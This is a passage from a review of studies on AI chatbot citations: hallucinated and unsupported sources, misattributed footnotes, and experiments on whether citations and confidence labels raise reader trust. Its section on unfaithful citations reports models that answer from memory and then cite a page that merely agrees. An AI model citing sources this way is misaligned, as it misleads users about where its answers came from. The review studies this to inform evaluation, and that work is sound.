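The best newer comparison is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, put 200 questions from law firms to three specialised legal products and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without being told which product wrote them. The specialised products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher for the strength of their citations.

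If this result is typical, a curated legal database now gives lawyers better sources but not more accurate answers. ChatGPT also handled gaps well, disclosing when it couldn't find a judgment or law and then answering from its training. Graders often gave these answers partial credit. This is close to an option the Japanese cancer study lacked, an unsourced answer with a clear warning.

The sample of products may be too favourable, however. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and some participants are Vals AI customers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent, so the test doesn't show whether LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have fixed the errors that Magesh and colleagues found.

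### Invented sources and unsupported claims

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, or because it exists but doesn't support the claim. The second kind is harder to catch, since the reader has to open the source and understand it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model then asks two follow-up questions, which makes the test more like a real conversation.

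The prompts required a citation for each factual claim, except in programming, where the judge looked for invented packages and functions. In the other subjects, software sampled up to five claims from each answer, retrieved the cited source, and checked whether it existed and supported the claim. On about 120 claims, the automatic judge agreed with people 97% of the time on whether the source was real and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

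Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, averaging 30% over the four subjects, compared with 60% without search. For GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode, search reduced the rate from 54% to 38%. Newer models have since replaced both.

For the research questions, the results distinguish the two kinds of failure. Without search, 28% of GPT-5.2's claims and 39% of Claude's had a source that didn't exist or that the model had described wrongly. With search, this fell to 6% and 7%. Claims lacked support much more often, in 74% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 84% for Claude without search, and in 52% and 30% with it. A claim can fail both checks, so the table below separates the overlapping cases:

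| Research questions | Bad source | Real source, no support | Supported by a real source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Search nearly doubled the share of GPT-5.2's claims that had proper support. Almost all of the gain came from fewer bad sources, since the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them hardly changed. With search, someone who checked only that each source existed would have approved nearly all of the citations, though about half of those claims lacked support.

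Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest that the models often couldn't open PDFs, the format of most research papers. GPT-5.2 cited more papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedias, which probably made Claude's claims easier to support. Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing easier sources as well as from better reading.

Search didn't help with every subject. In law, where most of the questions came from Magesh and colleagues, GPT-5.2's error rate was 34% without search and 36% with it, while Claude's fell from 45% to 33%. These rates look similar to Westlaw's 33% but are much worse, because they are per claim and Westlaw's is per answer. If each claim had a 33% chance of being wrong and errors were independent, 86% of answers with five claims would contain at least one error. Real errors cluster, so the share would be lower, but probably still well above 33%.

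On medical guidelines, the hallucination rate with search was 29% for Claude and 49% for GPT-5.2. These were general assistants searching the open web, so the figures may not apply to clinical products that search only selected medical literature. Both rates are far above the 4% in the German cancer-guideline experiment, partly because HalluHard counts a true claim with an inadequate citation as a hallucination and the German test didn't.

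### Claims with the wrong footnote

A claim may have support elsewhere even if the cited source doesn't support it. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined six "deep research" products, which search for many rounds and then write a long report. They reconstructed the steps each product displayed and compared its claims with everything it had retrieved.

A claim counted as misattributed if the cited page didn't support it but another retrieved page did, and as fabricated if no retrieved page supported it. For OpenAI's product, 15% of claims were fabricated and 7% were misattributed. The figures were 11% and 11% for Google's, and 11% and 21% for Salesforce's. Misattributed claims made up about a third to two thirds of the faulty claims, depending on the product. A misattributed claim may well be true, and better citation software could correct its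 footnote without changing the sentence.

These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers selected 100 tasks that were especially likely to produce hallucinations. It is still useful to separate misplaced footnotes from inventions, which are much worse for the reader, because a test that checks only the cited page would count both as the same error.

### Correct citations that didn't produce the answer

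Even a citation that supports the claim can give a false impression of how the model arrived at it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped cause the model to make it. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Germany retrieves a page that says it is Berlin. If the model answers from memory and then cites the page because the page agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, although the user sees the same sentence and footnote as if the model had used the page.

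Researchers tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to cite its sources, on questions answerable from Wikipedia. They took a short phrase from the model's first answer, such as "Emperor penguin", inserted it without context into a different passage, and asked the question again. A phrase without context doesn't support an answer, so a model that used its sources properly shouldn't have cited that passage.

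When the phrase was in a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time when it repeated the statement. The figure was 57% for relevant passages the model hadn't cited before and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that models often pick a source by matching words after they have settled on an answer.

Wallat and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. They measured how often the model cited a passage after they planted a phrase in it, and ordinary passages don't contain planted phrases. The altered passages were also about the right subject, so the model may have mistaken them for real support. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and that adding text could itself change how it reached the answer. The study shows that unfaithful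 citations occur, but not how common they are in current products.

A more direct test is to change the fact in the cited source and see whether the answer changes. In the experiments with falsified search results, models often repeated the false value, so the retrieved text must have determined many of their answers. In those cases, a citation to that text would have been faithful even though the answer was false.

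Faithfulness therefore doesn't guarantee truth, but it matters for honesty because a footnote implies that the answer came from the source. It also affects whether corrections reach users. If the software answers from memory and adds a footnote later, its answer won't change when editors correct the entry. The footnote will stop supporting the answer, or the software will find another page that agrees.

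Some products add citations in a separate step after writing the answer, as Magesh and colleagues suspected Westlaw's product did. These citations can't be faithful in this sense, however accurate they are. The claims WikiChat generates from the model's memory are an intermediate case, because they don't come from Wikipedia but are shown to the user only if Wikipedia supports them.

### Which sources chat assistants choose

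General assistants choose their sources from the open web, so the quality of those sources varies between products. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims about five subjects that attract misinformation, scoring source credibility separately from response groundedness. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics.

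An assistant may also fail to search when it should, and then the sources available to it don't help the user. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a test by Wired after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Some assistants gave wildly inaccurate answers, including that the capture hadn't happened.

### News questions in six languages

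Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, ran a much larger test over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News stories in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions. Accuracy ranged from 69% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash itself.

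Search was clearly necessary. In a separate comparison, the chatbots answered 89% to 97% of questions correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it. But the multiple-choice format overstates how accurate the products would be for users, who don't get five options to choose from. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

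The chatbots all did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi, but for Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one BBC Hindi story, Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The figure in English sources was 10% to 12%, and a model that found one of these sources chose the wrong option.

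The English figure in that example may have covered a different period or group, and nothing in the scoring shows which figure was closer to the truth. In about a third of all errors (490 of 1,497), the chatbot similarly found a relevant source with different details. If all those answers were in fact true, average accuracy would be 92% instead of 88%. As with the medical experiments, part of the score measures agreement with the source that supplied the answer key.

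Across the six chatbots, any relationship between citations and accuracy was too weak to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and got 85% of questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 85% of its answers and got 94% right.

The largest failures came from questions with a false premise, such as the wrong person or date. The researchers added the option "insufficient information to answer", but accuracy still fell to between 19% and 70%. The worst chatbot accepted the false premise 64% of the time. According to the summary *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Grok 4 scored highest and GPT-5 lowest.

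The legal products, by contrast, were most accurate on false-premise questions. This may be partly because Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it said that no relevant source existed, and because there were only 22 such questions. Curation could also help, because absence from a complete legal database is stronger evidence that a decision doesn't exist than absence from web search results is that an event didn't happen.

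### From the open web to a curated base

Suzgun and colleagues attribute 71.5% of the errors in their test to retrieval, because the search found either nothing useful or a source with different details. The exact figure is uncertain, since three language models assigned the causes and all three assigned the same cause in only 55% of cases. Search errors are also hard to separate from model errors, because the model writes the search query and chooses which results to rely on.

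Some of these errors would disappear with a curated base. For example, the BBC restricts automated access to its site, and three of the six chatbots almost never cited it. Their choice of sources may therefore reflect legal agreements and compliance with those restrictions as much as the quality of their search. A company that searches its own database doesn't have this problem, and it can exclude unreliable sites. But the database may have no entry for a local event that a web search would have found.

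Errors in reading the retrieved text are more likely to carry over, though their frequency depends heavily on the task. In the news test, about 2% of all answers were wrong because the chatbot misread, misattributed or overrode what it had found. In the test of Westlaw's product, reasoning errors contributed to hallucinations in about 20% of all answers. The comparison is rough because the legal product was two years older and had to write full answers instead of choosing an option. Still, the product with the more carefully curated source made far more of these errors, probably because a court's opinion is much harder to interpret than a number in a news story.

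## Experiments on how far readers trust cited answers

Earlier experiments measured how confident a model is in its wrong answers, but readers can also become too sure of an answer because it cites sources. To measure this, researchers show people answers with and without sources and ask how much they trust each answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to depend on the answer. Measuring either one doesn't show whether people end up believing something true.

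### Working links and broken ones

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. They rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. One group saw only the text, and another also saw links to sources.

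The links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Both effects are small, since individual ratings typically varied by more than a point. They are probably real, though a stricter test that reshuffled people among the groups gave weaker evidence for the effect on trust (p = 0.03) than the main analysis (p < 0.001).

Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. They conclude that links raise trust even when the links are invalid or hallucinated. But they changed only one link per answer and left the text alone, so the result shows that people rarely react to one bad link, not that a list of invented sources would raise trust as much as a genuine one.

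People who saw links made about 0.33 more clicks per page and stayed six seconds longer. Even if every extra click opened a source, they would have opened only about one source for every three answers.

### Citations to random pages

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 10. The citations came from a Google search run after ChatGPT had written its answer. Some participants instead saw random citations taken from other people's questions.

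Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so a single citation produced most of the gain. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones. Ding and colleagues say that even random citations raised trust, but their regression implies a gain of only about 0.13 points over no citations, which could be chance.

Much of the gap in trust between valid and random citations probably comes from chance differences between the groups. Each citation appeared as a number, and its web address became visible only when someone moved the mouse over it. People did this for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). For the rest, valid and random citations looked the same. For a tenth of the answers to produce an average gap of 0.27, checking would have had to lower trust by nearly 3 points, yet checked answers with random citations still averaged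 7.55.

People had less trust in the answers they checked than in the ones they didn't. Ding and colleagues think this is because doubtful people are more likely to check, though seeing a poor source could also create doubt. Surprisingly, people who had checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

### Do sources help people find the right answer?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured whether people reached the correct answers. In its main experiment, 308 people answered eight questions with two options each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Each question came with an AI answer, which was wrong half the time. The answer included an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers let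 participants open the links but asked them not to search elsewhere.

| What came with the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong | Their confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Sources helped whether the AI was right or wrong, while an explanation helped only when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw sources still gave the wrong answer about two thirds of the time, and they were more confident than people who saw none. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the last two rows are probably closest to ordinary use. In those rows, adding sources improved accuracy by about 2 points when the AI was right and 6 when it was wrong.

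Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, even people who opened a source were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who saw links but didn't open them and 20% of those who saw no links. Some of this difference may arise because careful people open more sources.

### Showing the evidence beside the answer

A product can also display its evidence directly, so users don't have to open another page. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a floating window with the steps of the analysis behind each claim about a dataset. People who saw the citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation.

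Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. They then added truthful notes, such as a list of supporting passages for the better answer and a statement that the other had no traceable origin. Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them. In the other 45% of comparisons with notes, they didn't choose the better answer even though the notes described the other one's faults. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

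Lower trust in a language model doesn't necessarily make people rely on it less. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 participants used a tool that matched each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. They reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change.

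People may also judge evidence by how it looks. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026) checked claims using an AI system that showed passages without naming their sources. Many complained about this, and some treated statistics as a sign of credibility. If trusting statistics in this way is common, an exact figure from a database may persuade people partly because it is exact, even when it is sixteen years old.

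### Labels that show confidence

A product could instead warn readers when an answer is doubtful. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it could come with source icons, a "high" or "low" confidence label, or a confidence score of 85% or 30%. The researchers showed both high and low confidence with right answers and with wrong ones.

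On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so an uninformative label affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right, though both effects were small. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high, yet medical answers, right and wrong together, averaged 3.6.

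When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer made a difference. Trust fell furthest when a wrong answer had been presented with high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should prefer cautious labels. Their experiment doesn't show how much a well-calibrated label would help, because its labels were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

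Readers may also misunderstand such labels. In interviews with eight people, some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or that matched the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Li and Aral tested colours instead of labels, highlighting statements with valid references in green and statements with conflicting evidence online in orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, more than links had raised it. They say trust fell whether or not the answer included green, but answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the version with both colours hardly changed trust. Readers may have been right to trust answers with only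 orange less, since orange marked disputed claims.

### When the source has a respected name

People often respect the name of a curated source, which could make its errors more persuasive as well as its accurate information. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues with 543 participants. Corrections of health misinformation were more effective when the researchers attributed them to a government health authority than to a chatbot or an unspecified source. In an experiment by Xie and Li with 120 participants, people found AI-generated health news harder to detect when it came from an authoritative source.

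An official appearance can make people more careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gave community health workers one chatbot styled as a health department and another styled as a friend. The official style led some of them to slow down and compare the answer with what they knew, while the friendly style encouraged them to accept answers uncritically. These workers already knew many of the answers, but most patients would not.

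Evidence on whether people distinguish between cited sources is mixed. Microsoft Copilot users interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) trusted links for factual questions regardless of which website they led to. AOP's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) reports that people are more likely to accept an answer without clicking if they trust the source it names. AOP represents UK publishers, which have an interest in showing that AI companies benefit from their names. Neither result comes from an experiment that changed only the source's name, so it is unclear how much extra trust a link to Wikipedia or a medical guideline creates.

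### How often people open the sources

The best figures on ordinary use come from Pew Research Center, which analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. According to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, 12,593 of their 68,879 searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of those searches. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of them, compared with 15% of searches without an overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same rates and adds that people ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% without one.

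People who stop searching may have found what they needed, and many searches are too trivial to check. But with so few clicks, readers have little chance of catching an error. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* that about one in nine claims in these overviews lacks support from its cited sources. If readers checked one random claim with each click, they would find an unsupported one on about one visit in 900.

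By contrast, 96% of the 1,000 US adults who use AI in Warren and colleagues' survey said they verify answers at least some of the time, most commonly by looking up more information online. Both findings can be true, since someone who checks one answer in a hundred also checks "some of the time", and looking elsewhere doesn't count as a click on a cited source.

### Careful readers and everyone else

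Citations could help careful readers catch errors, or they could make an answer seem more reliable than it is. Measuring trust alone isn't enough to tell which. If cited answers are true more often, people are right to trust them more, even without opening the source. In the earlier test of news chatbots, however, there was no clear link between citing sources and accuracy.

The experiment with 308 participants is more useful because it measured accuracy. Sources helped some people reject wrong answers, but they also made people more confident on questions where most still accepted the wrong answer. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many people open the links.

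In that experiment, people opened a source for about 25% of the wrong answers that had links. If opening one raised their chance of being right from 20% to 37%, checking produced about 4 more right answers per hundred. At the 1% rate on Google, it would produce about 0.2 more. The extra trust doesn't seem to require clicking, since it appeared in Ding and colleagues' experiment even though people left about 90% of cited answers unchecked. For quick searches, then, the unearned authority that links give an answer probably has a larger effect than the checking they allow.

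That conclusion may not apply to a doctor or lawyer with a serious question, who has much stronger reasons to check. Survey experiments encourage more care than ordinary use in some ways and less in others. Paid participants look at an answer for longer than they might otherwise (at least 30 seconds in Warren and colleagues' experiment), and questions about trust encourage them to look for faults. But they have little to lose from a wrong answer, often can't search elsewhere, and have no time to learn which products to trust.

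The Washington Post has run a similar experiment on its readers, although Li and Aral think only search companies can run such experiments on real users. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed the test, in which the newspaper randomly showed some readers AI answers that cited up to five of its own articles. The analysis covered 37,561 readers, who were using the site for their own purposes. It examined which news they read, not whether they trusted the answers or came to believe something true.

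Opening a source also protects readers against only some errors. In the experiment with 308 participants, the linked pages were mostly accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong, so people could find the truth by reading them. But if a curated knowledge base contains a false entry and the model repeats it, the source will match the answer, and a reader who checks it will have more reason to believe the false claim than one who doesn't.
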